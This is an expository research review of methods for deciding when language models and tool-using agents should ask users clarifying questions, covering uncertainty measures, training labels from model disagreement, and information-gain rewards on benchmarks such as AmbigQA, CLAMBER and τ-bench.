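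Role-playing simulators are probably too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely ambiguous or frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulators like these make asking questions look more useful than it is, because every question gets a prompt and useful reply. Real people often leave out what the agent needs, as they did in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks.

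The choice of simulator also affects test results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American English. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Even if that holds for testing, training requires a more accurate simulator, because the model has thousands of chances to find and exploit the simulator's errors.

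### Whose interpretations count

Zhang and colleagues' method can reward a question only for separating interpretations that annotators recorded. Each query has at most five annotators, so less common interpretations will often be missing, and a question that would help users who meant one of them gets no reward. Some of the recorded differences hardly need a question. When asked for the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier, one annotator answered in kilograms and another in pounds. The method treats these as two users who want different things, so a question about units would score higher than either answer, although a reply giving both units would serve everyone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't give such a reply.

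They deal with the problem of interpretation mainly by keeping every annotator's reading instead of reducing them to a majority label. They also found that the first stage of training may not need people to find the ambiguities. Example questions based on both human answers and Llama 2's own varied answers worked best, but those based only on Llama 2's answers worked at least as well as those based only on human answers. Llama 2's final score was 28.3 with its own answers and 25.9 with human answers, and the differences were smaller for the other two models.

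The training kept every reading but ignored how common each one was. The football example gives soccer two of the three annotators' votes, but the actual training created one user per distinct answer, so a reading shared by four annotators counted no more than one chosen by a single annotator. This makes asking look more valuable than it would be to a typical group of users, most of whom may have meant the same thing.

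## Measuring uncertainty about what the user means

Zhang, Knox and Choi's training taught models to ask when a query was ambiguous, but also when they didn't know the answer. The user can usually help only with the ambiguity. A model that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to ask therefore has to distinguish uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the answer.

### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

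Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers to each of these questions:

| Question | Model's answers | Entropy now | Entropy after the user explains what they mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who voiced the snake in "The Jungle Book"? | Sterling Holloway 0.5, Scarlett Johansson 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In which city did the first Rotary Club open in 1905? | Chicago 0.5, New York 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

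The first question comes from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026). Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Johansson in the 2016 one, so the model can answer once the user says which film they mean. The second question is already clear, and the user doesn't know the city, so the model should look it up or admit that it isn't sure. A threshold on the entropy of the answers would treat the two questions alike.

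If $Y$ is the answer and $M$ is what the user means, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;M) + H(Y \mid M)$$

The first part, $I(Y;M)$, is the uncertainty that would disappear if the model knew the user's meaning, and it is the only part a clarifying question can remove. The second, $H(Y \mid M)$, is the uncertainty that would remain on average. The split is 1 + 0 in the snake example and 0 + 1 in the Rotary Club example. Researchers often call the first part aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

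Sometimes a model is uncertain only because a request has several correct answers, so it doesn't need to ask a question or search. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes requests like "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", where the model's probability may be split between the two answers even though either will do. The study used 539 trivia questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one with a crucial detail missing. It tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty identified five models' mistakes, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

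The entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning, scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions. The score fell to 0.444 when the test also included questions with missing details, where any answer other than a request for clarification counted as a mistake. The other 15 measures also got worse. Missing details tended to lower the models' measured uncertainty, so even a perfect way of splitting the entropy would miss some ambiguous questions.

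### Asking the model whether a question is ambiguous

An early approach was to have the model judge the question itself. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, did this with prompts alone:

1. The model reads a few example questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, followed by the user's question. Its probability of labelling the new question as ambiguous serves as a score.
2. If the question counts as clear, the model answers it. Otherwise, a second prompt gets the model to write a clarifying question.
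3. The model answers the original question with the user's reply in view.

CLAM was tested on 200 trivia questions, each in a clear version and a vague one. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?". A language model with access to the clear version played the user. A correct answer scored 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification of a question that was already clear.

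A version of GPT-3 scored 34 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 38 when told to ask about ambiguous questions, 48 when it always asked, and 54 with CLAM. Without the penalty for unnecessary questions, always asking did almost as well as CLAM (53.5 against 54.8), so CLAM's advantage came from asking fewer unnecessary questions. The scores under different penalties imply that CLAM asked unnecessarily on only about 7% of the clear questions it got right.

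Kuhn and colleagues concluded that models could detect ambiguity but rarely acted on it. Su and Cardie found much the same in newer models, and also found that models were even less likely to ask for clarification when they received retrieved documents along with the question, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

But CLAM's test was easy in one respect, because a "she" with no name attached is obvious from the wording. Spotting many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA requires knowing the subject, for example that there is more than one "Jungle Book" film. This is partly why Kuhn and colleagues built their own test.

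### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, try to measure ambiguity without asking the model about it directly. Their method, INTENT-SIM, first appeared in a 2023 preprint. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. It then plays the user and writes ten replies to that question, with some randomness.
3. A smaller model compares every pair of replies. Two replies go in the same group if one of them, read together with the question, implies the other.
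4. Each group stands for one thing the user might mean, and its share of the replies serves as its probability. The entropy of these shares is the ambiguity score.

In one example, a model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French and asks what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% describe part of a car and 40% describe a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. In another example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether this means awards or nominations. In this case, 80% of the replies say awards, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

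The entropy is lower when one meaning is much more likely than the others, which is useful because a clarifying question would then help fewer users. For the Rotary Club question, the simulated replies should all mean the same thing, so the entropy should be near zero no matter how unsure the model is about the city.

Zhang and Choi want the model to ask when the request is ambiguous and the model could answer correctly after a clarification, but INTENT-SIM checks only the first condition. A model that can't correctly say how many Grammys Houston won would get the same score as one that can give both numbers.

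The grouping can also hide ambiguity. If one simulated user replies "the trunk of the car", another "the wooden trunk" and a third just "the trunk", both specific replies imply the vague one, so all three end up in one group and the entropy is zero.

### Choosing a fixed share of requests to clarify

Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on three tasks:

- Question answering. The 1,482 questions came from AmbigQA, and 652 of them were ambiguous. The intended answers came from people who had answered the original question, so common readings appeared more often than rare ones.
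- Translation from English to French. "That is so sweet!" needs a different adjective for a kind person than for a dessert. This test had 88 ambiguous sentences and 176 clear ones.
- Natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Whether a cake that was "like eating sand" was inedible depends on how literally one takes "inedible". All 504 pairs were ambiguous.

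Each method ranked the inputs by how much they seemed to need clarification. The top 10%, 20% or 30% received a clarifying question and a simulated user's reply, and the model then answered all the inputs, clarified or not. Each method's score is the resulting improvement as a percentage of the improvement from clarifying every input. Choosing inputs at random would score 10%, 20% and 30% on average. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and replies after seeing the possible meanings, so that badly worded questions wouldn't affect the comparison.

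The table averages results over six combinations of task and model, where the models are GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2. AUROC here measures how well each method identifies the inputs that benefit from clarification.

| Method | AUROC | Gain from clarifying 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Low probability of the model's own answer | 0.52 | 7% | 16% | 22% |
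| Asking the model if it needs a follow-up question | 0.48 | 7% | 17% | 28% |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.54 | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| INTENT-SIM | 0.55 | 14% | 22% | 31% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations, but never exceeded 0.63. With a budget of 30%, it did about as well as choosing at random. Asking the model directly, which resembles CLAM's first step, did no better than chance here, perhaps because the ambiguities were subtler.

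In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Zhang and Choi reported that clarifying 10% of inputs gave twice the gain of choosing inputs at random. Their results show this for only one of the six combinations, and they left the claim out of the published abstract. They also suggest in the preprint that the results were weak at larger budgets because ten replies can produce only a few different entropy values, so many inputs tie.

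The entropy of sampled answers did almost as well as INTENT-SIM, although it does not distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge. Missing knowledge mattered in this test. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 51.8% to 61.8%, so it still got 38% wrong. A better method would have to predict those failures as well as detect ambiguity.

### Training on queries the model finds ambiguous

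Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, use a model's uncertainty to choose its training examples instead of triggering questions directly. Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers AmbigQA's 10,036 training queries, and a program separates those it handles correctly from the rest.
2. For each query it got wrong, the model writes a more specific version, or repeats the query if it seems clear.
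3. A program measures how much the rewording reduces the model's uncertainty and keeps the queries with a large enough drop.
4. The model writes a clarification request about whatever the rewording added.
5. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to make these requests. An equal number of correctly answered queries helps it keep its ability to answer.

In one case, the query "How many pages in a brave new world?" became a query about the 1932 edition by Aldous Huxley. The clarifying question was then which edition the user meant.

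The uncertainty in the third step concerns the wording of the query, not its answer. For a query $x$ of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), $H_{x,i}$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $i$. The drop between the query and its rewording $x'$ is

$$\text{InfoGain} = H_x - H_{x'}, \qquad H_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_{x,i}$$

Kim and colleagues set the threshold for this drop at 0.1. The threshold had little effect for Llama 2 7B, since raising it to 0.3 left the number of training examples at 3,088. Only 1,544 correctly answered queries were available, so the method took the same number of wrongly answered queries, choosing those with the largest drops.

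The measure is also indirect. "Huxley" is easy to predict after "Aldous", so adding the author's full name can lower the average entropy even if it doesn't clarify which edition the user means.

It was still useful for choosing training examples. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and measured its F1 score (0 to 100) for detecting ambiguity on five question sets from outside AmbigQA. The model averaged 64.5 with this method, 60.8 when trained on all 10,036 queries with human labels, and 62.0 when trained on the human-labelled ambiguous queries with the highest answer entropy.

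A further test on four of these sets changed only the choice of ambiguous examples:

| Queries used as ambiguous examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous by people, smallest drop | 55.1 |
| Labelled ambiguous by people, random | 57.7 |
| Labelled ambiguous by people, largest drop | 59.1 |
| Largest drop, whatever the human label | 61.4 |

So the model learned more from queries that it found ambiguous itself, even though people had labelled some of them as clear. But it had also answered those queries wrongly, so some of the training may have taught it to ask when it lacked the answer. The researchers found that their method caused the least over-asking of any training method they compared. However, they tested this only on clear questions that the model had answered correctly before training, so they couldn't tell whether it now asked for clarification on clear questions it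 had never been able to answer.

The method is based on the idea that ambiguity depends on a model's knowledge. A query about a "national championship" might concern tennis or golf, but it isn't ambiguous to a model with knowledge of only one of them. Tang and colleagues develop this idea into CIRCLECLAR, which tests a question's meaning and the model's knowledge together. The model first lists every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, it writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as one that names the 1967 film, and then answers that question several times. CIRCLECLAR keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again.

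The number of answers left helps determine whether the model should answer, ask or decline. In 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations, CIRCLECLAR was more accurate than the alternatives at recovering the answers a model knew.

A model's knowledge limits the ambiguity it can detect, but it is a questionable guide to when the model should ask. A model that has learned about only the 2016 film will answer "Johansson" even when the user means the 1967 one. Even the strongest model in the study had learned considerably fewer of the valid answers to AmbigQA's questions than people had recorded.

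### Routing uncertainty to the user or to the world

An agent with software tools can often fill gaps in its knowledge by looking things up. In an example from *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks to switch to a later flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the agent can find the ticket number and the available flights in the airline's records. The researchers examined 19,022 steps involving uncertainty in customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test for agents. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was in the records, the rules or some other source the agent could check, and in the other 10.9% it had to come from the user.

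Their agent, PROUR, decides before each step whether to ask the user, check the world or act:

1. A language model writes five guesses at the user's goal and, for each one, samples four possible next actions.
2. It then gives every distinct action a probability under each goal. Let $p_k$ be the probabilities under goal $k$, and $\bar p$ their average over all $K$ goals.
3. The program computes two quantities:

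$$\text{AU} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

4. If AU is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, if EU is above 0.20, it checks the world. If neither is above its threshold, it acts.

AU and EU are the two parts of the entropy described at the start of this section, but calculated over actions instead of answers. The drawing experiments used the same formula to compare copies of a model instead of possible goals.

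Suppose there are two possible goals and two flights. If one goal clearly calls for the first flight and the other for the second, AU is 1 bit and EU is 0, so the agent asks the user. If both flights are equally likely under either goal, AU is 0 and EU is 1 bit, so it checks. The agent considers AU first because what it needs to check may depend on the goal.

A small model then writes the question for the user or the query for the check. It is trained with a reward for how much each exchange reveals. Another model runs the check using tools with read-only access to records.

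The researchers chose the thresholds using 240 labelled steps from retail tasks, then tested the router on 240 steps from airline tasks. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for asking, checking and acting, was 74.0%. This suggests that roughly one decision in four was wrong, although macro-F1 isn't an error rate. A language model given only a prompt describing the three options scored 54.2%. On the retail steps, the router's F1 was lowest for asking (68%) and highest for checking (76%).

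The table gives the results on complete tasks with a simulated customer, averaged over the retail and airline tests. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Checks per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | – | – | 28.9 |
| Best earlier method | 23.6% | 2.4 | – | 23.5 |
| Checking only | 22.9% | – | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Asking only | 25.2% | 2.0 | – | 23.2 |
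| Prompted router | 25.8% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 21.3 |

Checking and asking together did better than either alone, but the evidence that the entropy rule beats a simple prompt is weaker. PROUR's lead over the prompted router was 3.5 percentage points on 115 retail tasks (about four tasks) and 1.3 points on 50 airline tasks (less than one task). On a newer version of the benchmark, PROUR led 29.0% to 26.3% overall but did worse on the airline tasks.

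Stronger agents benefited too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 37.1% of the tasks alone and 48.2% with PROUR. It reached 46.9% when an untrained model wrote the questions and checks, so most of the gain didn't depend on the special training.

The thresholds don't transfer perfectly between models. With GLM-4-32B, the agent completed 33.3% of tasks using the original thresholds and 37.0% after the researchers reset them to 0.20 for asking and 0.08 for checking.

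The rule also depends on the five guesses at the user's goal. If all five make the same wrong assumption about what "later" means, they will lead to similar actions, so AU will be low and the agent won't ask.

Each routing decision takes about 30 calls to a language model. Limiting the agent to 16 such decisions per task cut the average time from 697 to 559 seconds, and the success rate was slightly higher, at 29.4%. Questions and checks beyond that limit apparently gave the agent little it could use.

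## Training labels made from disagreement between models

Measuring uncertainty for every decision, as PROUR does, takes many calls to a language model. Developers could reduce the number of calls during use by measuring uncertainty in advance and using the results to train one model that decides on its own. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) do this without collecting new human labels. They give each training query to five language models and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the query is unclear.

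### How CLAIM makes its training data

Each query goes through up to seven steps:

1. Five models from different developers (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Kimi-K2 and Ling-flash-2.0) each answer the query once.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then groups the answers with similar lists.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the five answers as its probability. An entropy of 0.45 or more is a vote for asking.
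4. A reasoning model reads the query and judges whether it lacks information needed for a precise answer. This is the second vote.
5. If the two votes conflict, a third model considers the evidence behind both and makes the final decision.
6. If the query needs clarification, DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions about different missing details, along with a simulated user's reply to each.
7. The five models answer the query again with each question and reply in view. The program keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

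The last step measures information gain, $E_1 - E_2$, where $E_1$ is the entropy before the question and $E_2$ is the entropy after the reply. Suppose five answers to "Recommend some coffee shops" all differ, so $E_1$ is 1.61. If four of the five answers agree after the user names a city, $E_2$ is 0.50 and the gain is 1.11. If only two agree after the user gives a budget, the gain is 0.28, so the program keeps the question about the city.

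CLAIM simulates only one reply per question instead of averaging over possible replies, so it can choose a question because its simulated reply happened to be unusually specific.

Creating a training example takes at most seven language model calls if the query needs no clarification, and up to 25 if it does. Creating 1,000 examples uses about 5.7 million tokens. Once trained, the model handles each query in a single call.

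Supervised fine-tuning first teaches that model, Llama 3.1 8B, to state its decision and then write either an answer or a question about one missing detail. GRPO then trains it with four sampled responses per query. The reward depends on whether the decision matches the label, the content is plausible and the format is right.

GRPO only compares responses to the same query, so if all four responses make the same decision, the model learns nothing about when to ask. GRPO has the most effect on queries where the model is inconsistent, and Yang and colleagues concentrate this stage on queries with scattered answers or conflicting votes.

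### One dissenting answer is enough

Five answers can split in only seven ways:

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Entropy (bits) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | answer |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | ask |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 | ask |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.37 | ask |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.52 | ask |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.92 | ask |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.32 | ask |

Yang and colleagues explain that they set the threshold at 0.45, just below the 0.50 entropy of a 4 to 1 split, so that one model differing from the other four would count. They must have used natural logarithms, because the same split has an entropy of 0.72 in bits. Both values are above 0.45, so using bits would produce the same labels.

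No split has an entropy between 0 and 0.50, so any threshold in that range would produce identical labels. The first vote therefore only checks whether all five models agree. The threshold would have to be between 0.50 and 0.67 to ignore a single dissenting model.

Such a strict test is sensitive to stray answers. If each of the five models has an independent 5% chance of giving an odd answer to a clear query, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. With a 10% chance for each model, it is about 41%. The second and third models have to catch these false alarms.

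### What disagreement between models measures

A single model often interprets an ambiguous question in only one way, so if Yang and colleagues had sampled one model five times, its answers would often have agreed. This is why *Why Don't You Know?* found that missing details lowered measured uncertainty. Different models may interpret the question differently. When Zhang, Knox and Choi asked about the highest-paid football player, GPT-4 and Claude took "football" to mean soccer, while Gemini took it to mean American football.

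But GPT-4 and Claude also named different soccer players, and knowing the sport wouldn't have settled that disagreement. As with a single model, the entropy of the answers doesn't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

To compare the two approaches, Yang and colleagues measured how often each one flagged queries as unclear on three test sets:

| Test set | Queries labelled unclear | Flagged by sampling one model | Flagged by comparing several models |
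|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% |

Comparing several models gave a flagging rate closer to the true rate on IN3 and CLAMBER, but it flagged too many queries on CLAMBER and ClariLM-test. The rates don't show whether either approach flagged the right queries.

Other researchers use disagreement between models to find wrong answers rather than unclear questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models on ten tasks. When a model kept giving the same answer, the other models disagreed with it more if that answer was wrong.

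*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this measure identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrongly answered that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability. The question is clear and a user who asks it can't supply the date, but CLAIM's first vote would still count a disagreement like this as a reason to ask for clarification.

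Requests with several correct answers also cause false alarms. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the example of asking for the name of an animal that lives in the desert. Five models might name five different animals and reach the maximum entropy in the table.

### What each source of labels contributes

Yang and colleagues trained versions of the model on different labels and tested each version on three datasets. ClariLM-test has about 2,000 synthetic queries made for ClariLM, an earlier clarification model that Zhao and Dou helped develop. IN3 has 108 task instructions, most vague. The third dataset has about 3,200 queries from *CLAMBER*, for which Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected eight kinds of unclear query and had five linguistic experts check the labels.

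The table shows how often each version correctly chose between asking and answering. The last row follows from the share of unclear queries in each set.

| Model or training labels | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 61.35% | 78.70% | 54.87% |
| Entropy only | 74.60% | 79.63% | 48.59% |
| Judging model only | 73.40% | 76.85% | 51.41% |
| Both, with conflicts settled | 79.60% | 85.19% | 61.99% |
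| Both, plus GRPO (the final model) | 81.85% | 87.04% | 65.18% |
| ClariLM | 81.25% | 89.72% | 64.23% |
| Always asking | 61.90% | 87.96% | 50.00% |

IN3 is a weak test of when to ask, because so many of its instructions need clarification that always asking outperforms the final CLAIM model. The other two sets are better tests.

On ClariLM-test, either kind of label alone raised accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. On CLAMBER, each made the model worse. The version trained on entropy labels scored 48.59%, slightly below chance, and its F1 score implies that it asked for clarification roughly half the time, whether or not the query was clear.

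On CLAMBER, both single-label versions scored below all seven untrained models, the weakest of which reached 53.14%. Even on ClariLM-test, three larger untrained models scored higher than either version. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that both versions outperform the untrained models.

Some of CLAMBER's categories suggest why entropy makes a poor label by itself. "When did he land on the moon?" counts as unclear because nothing identifies "he", but five models could easily all assume Neil Armstrong and give the same date. Another category contains queries about invented things, which CLAMBER labels as needing a clarifying question. If all five models reply that they don't recognize the thing, the entropy is zero. A clear but difficult factual question can also easily get different answers from the models, which raises the entropy even though the question needs no clarification.

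Some of CLAMBER's labels are doubtful. Many come from AmbigQA, which counts "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because it lists both Benito Mussolini and the Fascists as answers. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) points out that one reply can mention both. But doubtful labels affect every model's score, so they don't explain why training on entropy made the model worse.

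Combining the two votes raised accuracy on CLAMBER by more than ten points over either vote alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that entropy and the judging model capture different aspects of ambiguity. That may be true, but a third model decided the label whenever the two votes conflicted, which happened on 5,242 training queries (52.42%), about as often as it would if both votes were coin tosses. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the third model being a better judge. Training a version on the third model's decisions alone would help to settle this, but the ablations don't include one.

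Yang and colleagues also ran the labelling pipeline directly on the test queries. It chose correctly on 71.95% of ClariLM-test and 59.62% of CLAMBER, which is worse than the models trained on its combined labels. If many of the pipeline's mistakes are random, training on thousands of examples could average them out. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models in the pipeline, did about as well as the full pipeline on CLAMBER (58.96%) and better on ClariLM-test (77.83%). Most of the pipeline's benefit therefore seems to come from training on its output rather than from the quality of its individual decisions.

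Choosing questions by information gain mainly improved what the model asked about. Without this step, the share of questions about the right missing detail, as judged by another language model, fell from 55% to 43% on ClariLM-test and from 62% to 45% on CLAMBER. Accuracy in deciding when to ask fell by only about two points on each.

GRPO, by contrast, improved decisions about when to ask on all three datasets, but on IN3 the share of questions about the right detail fell from 72% to 63%. Its reward didn't measure how much a question would reveal. On CLAMBER, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that GRPO raised the share of unclear queries that prompted a question from about 63% to 74%, and the share of clear queries that prompted an unnecessary one from about 39% to 44%.

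### Comparison with ClariLM

CLAIM was trained on about 10,000 examples and ClariLM on about 120,000, yet they performed similarly. Yang and colleagues reproduced ClariLM themselves for the comparison. CLAIM was slightly ahead on every measure on CLAMBER. On ClariLM-test, it was 0.6 points more accurate and asked about the right detail more often (57% against 53%), even though ClariLM was trained on data made in the same way as the test set.

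ClariLM did better on all four IN3 measures, which cover the decision to ask and the quality of the questions. Its lead in accuracy on IN3 comes from getting about three more instructions right.

ClariLM also had the higher F1 on ClariLM-test (85.48 against 84.97), because it asked more often. The published scores imply that it asked a clarifying question for roughly 89% of the unclear queries and 32% of the clear ones, while CLAIM did so for about 83% and 20%. The better choice depends on how much an unnecessary question bothers the user.

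CLAIM's twelvefold saving in training examples doesn't mean an equal saving in compute, because generating the examples also takes compute. At 5.7 million tokens per 1,000 examples, its data took about 57 million tokens to generate, mostly from models much larger than the one it trains.

Three experts and a group of ordinary users also compared CLAIM's responses with those of other models, using 100 queries per comparison. They preferred CLAIM's response more often than not against most of the models. Its advantage was smaller against the larger models, where more comparisons ended in ties. The evaluators judged responses to other people's requests, so the study doesn't show whether CLAIM's questions would have helped them with their own.

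### Whether the judging model brings in human supervision

CLAIM needs no human annotation of its training queries, but its labels still depend indirectly on human judgement. A judging model can recognise an incomplete request only because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing, and often on human feedback as well. The researchers also describe what to look for in the model's prompt.

Su and Cardie found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely act on it. Training labels made from disagreement between models may be a good use of that recognition. A judging model turns it into examples from which another model can learn to ask clarifying questions.

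Entropy labels depend less directly on human judgement, because no model has to classify requests as clear or unclear. People still influence the labels, since human writing shaped the probabilities the five models assign to answers. The results on CLAMBER don't show that adding a human-derived judgement solves the problem, because the judging model's labels were almost as poor on their own.

The drawback of using models' judgements as labels is that nobody checks them. He et al. had Mistral-Large-3 add questions meant to be ambiguous to existing conversations, and people who then reviewed the questions found that many were clear. In one, the user asked when the services of "this division" were available, but had already mentioned working in the Northeast division. In another, the user asked "Which one has the best battery life?", which only calls for a comparison of the devices under discussion.

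He and colleagues kept such deceptively ambiguous questions as examples of when not to ask. They trained small models on 3,509 examples, including these, and reached 96.6% accuracy on a test set of 383, where never asking would score 72.8%. Without the deceptively ambiguous questions in training, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply. The result shows that a few thousand carefully checked labels can be enough for high accuracy on a well-defined task. It isn't comparable with CLAIM's scores, because the test examples came from the same process as the training data and covered a narrower kind of ambiguity.

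People can also agree on labels like these. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 of the test examples and disagreed on only four, all deceptively ambiguous questions. The three annotators who judged CoDraw turns agreed barely more often than they would by chance, but they were deciding whether they would ask a question, not whether a request had more than one meaning.

A compromise would be to have people check only the difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to direct human experts' effort in a text-labelling project. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances, their majority label was less accurate the more they disagreed. In CLAIM, people would have to check 5,242 queries to review every conflict, which would save less than half the work of labelling every query. Checking a few hundred of those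 conflicts would be enough to estimate how often the third model decides correctly.

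## Rewarding a question by how much its answer reveals

Yang and colleagues chose CLAIM's questions by how much a reply lowered the entropy of five models' answers. A drop in entropy means the models agree more, but they may agree on the wrong answer. Two systems from 2026 therefore reward a question if the user's reply makes a model assign more probability to what the user wanted. One trains a small model to ask questions on behalf of tool-using agents. The other, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about documents and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear.

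### How the reward works

Let $G$ be the user's true goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the reply. The reward is

$$R = \ln P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \ln P(G \mid x) = \ln \frac{P(G \mid x, Q, A)}{P(G \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a customer asks for a later flight and means the evening one, and the model gives that flight a probability of 0.2. The model asks what time would suit, the customer says "after work", and the probability rises to 0.6. The reward is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the probability had fallen to 0.1, the reward would have been $\ln(0.1/0.2) = \ln 0.5$, or about −0.69.

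Bayes' theorem gives another way to read this. A question doesn't change what the user wants, so the reward also equals

$$R = \ln \frac{P(A \mid G, Q, x)}{P(A \mid Q, x)}.$$

In the example, "after work" is three times as likely from a customer who wants the evening flight as from customers in general. Nearly every customer would say yes to "Do you still want to change your flight?", so that question gets almost no reward.

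Averaging $R$ over all possible goals and replies, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives the information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy. For a single reply, though, $R$ and the drop in entropy can disagree. Suppose the model is evenly split between a morning and an evening flight, and the customer wants the evening one. If the model misreads the reply and moves to 0.9 for the morning, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, but the reward is $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or −1.61.

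The reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 also earns 1.10, although the model would still almost certainly pick the wrong flight. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 earns only 0.41. Like an entropy threshold, the reward does not account for how much a wrong guess would matter.

The main advantage of this reward is that it scores each question separately. A reward for task outcomes gives nothing to an agent that asks the right question but then fails the task. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it has nothing to learn from when they all receive the same outcome score. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training this happened in 31% to 38% of groups of five attempts on two sets of tasks, and in 76% of groups on a set of long customer-service tasks.

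### A clarifier for tool-using agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied the reward to τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that also served to test PROUR. They left the agent as it was and added a separate model, the clarifier, based on the small Qwen3-1.7B. It works as follows:

1. The agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, and gets a result.
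2. The clarifier reads the conversation and the result. It then either stays silent or asks one question about what the user wants. Its prompt tells it not to ask for anything the tools could find.
3. A simulated user replies, and the agent continues with the exchange in view.

During training, the clarifier writes eight candidate questions at each of 2,676 points in retail conversations. The simulated user replies to each question, and a program computes the reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then updates the clarifier.

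**Length normalisation.** The true goal in τ-bench is a short text. In one task, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and to use a particular gift card. To find the text's probability, a program feeds it to the model one token at a time and records the probability of each next token. Adding up the logarithms would favour long goals. If a reply made every token 10% more probable, the total would rise by 1.9 for a goal of 20 tokens and by 9.5 for one of 100. Deng and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens $L$:

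$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\ln P(g_j \mid x, Q, A, g_{<j}) - \ln P(g_j \mid x, g_{<j})\Big]$$

Here $g_j$ is token $j$ of the goal and $g_{<j}$ is the text before it.

In the sneaker task, the average log-probability before any question was −3.26. One candidate question was whether the customer still wanted the grey leather sneakers. The customer said yes, the average fell to −3.32, and the reward was −0.05. Another candidate question was how the customer wanted to pay. The customer named the gift card, the average rose to −2.62, and the reward was +0.65, so a typical token became about 1.9 times as probable.

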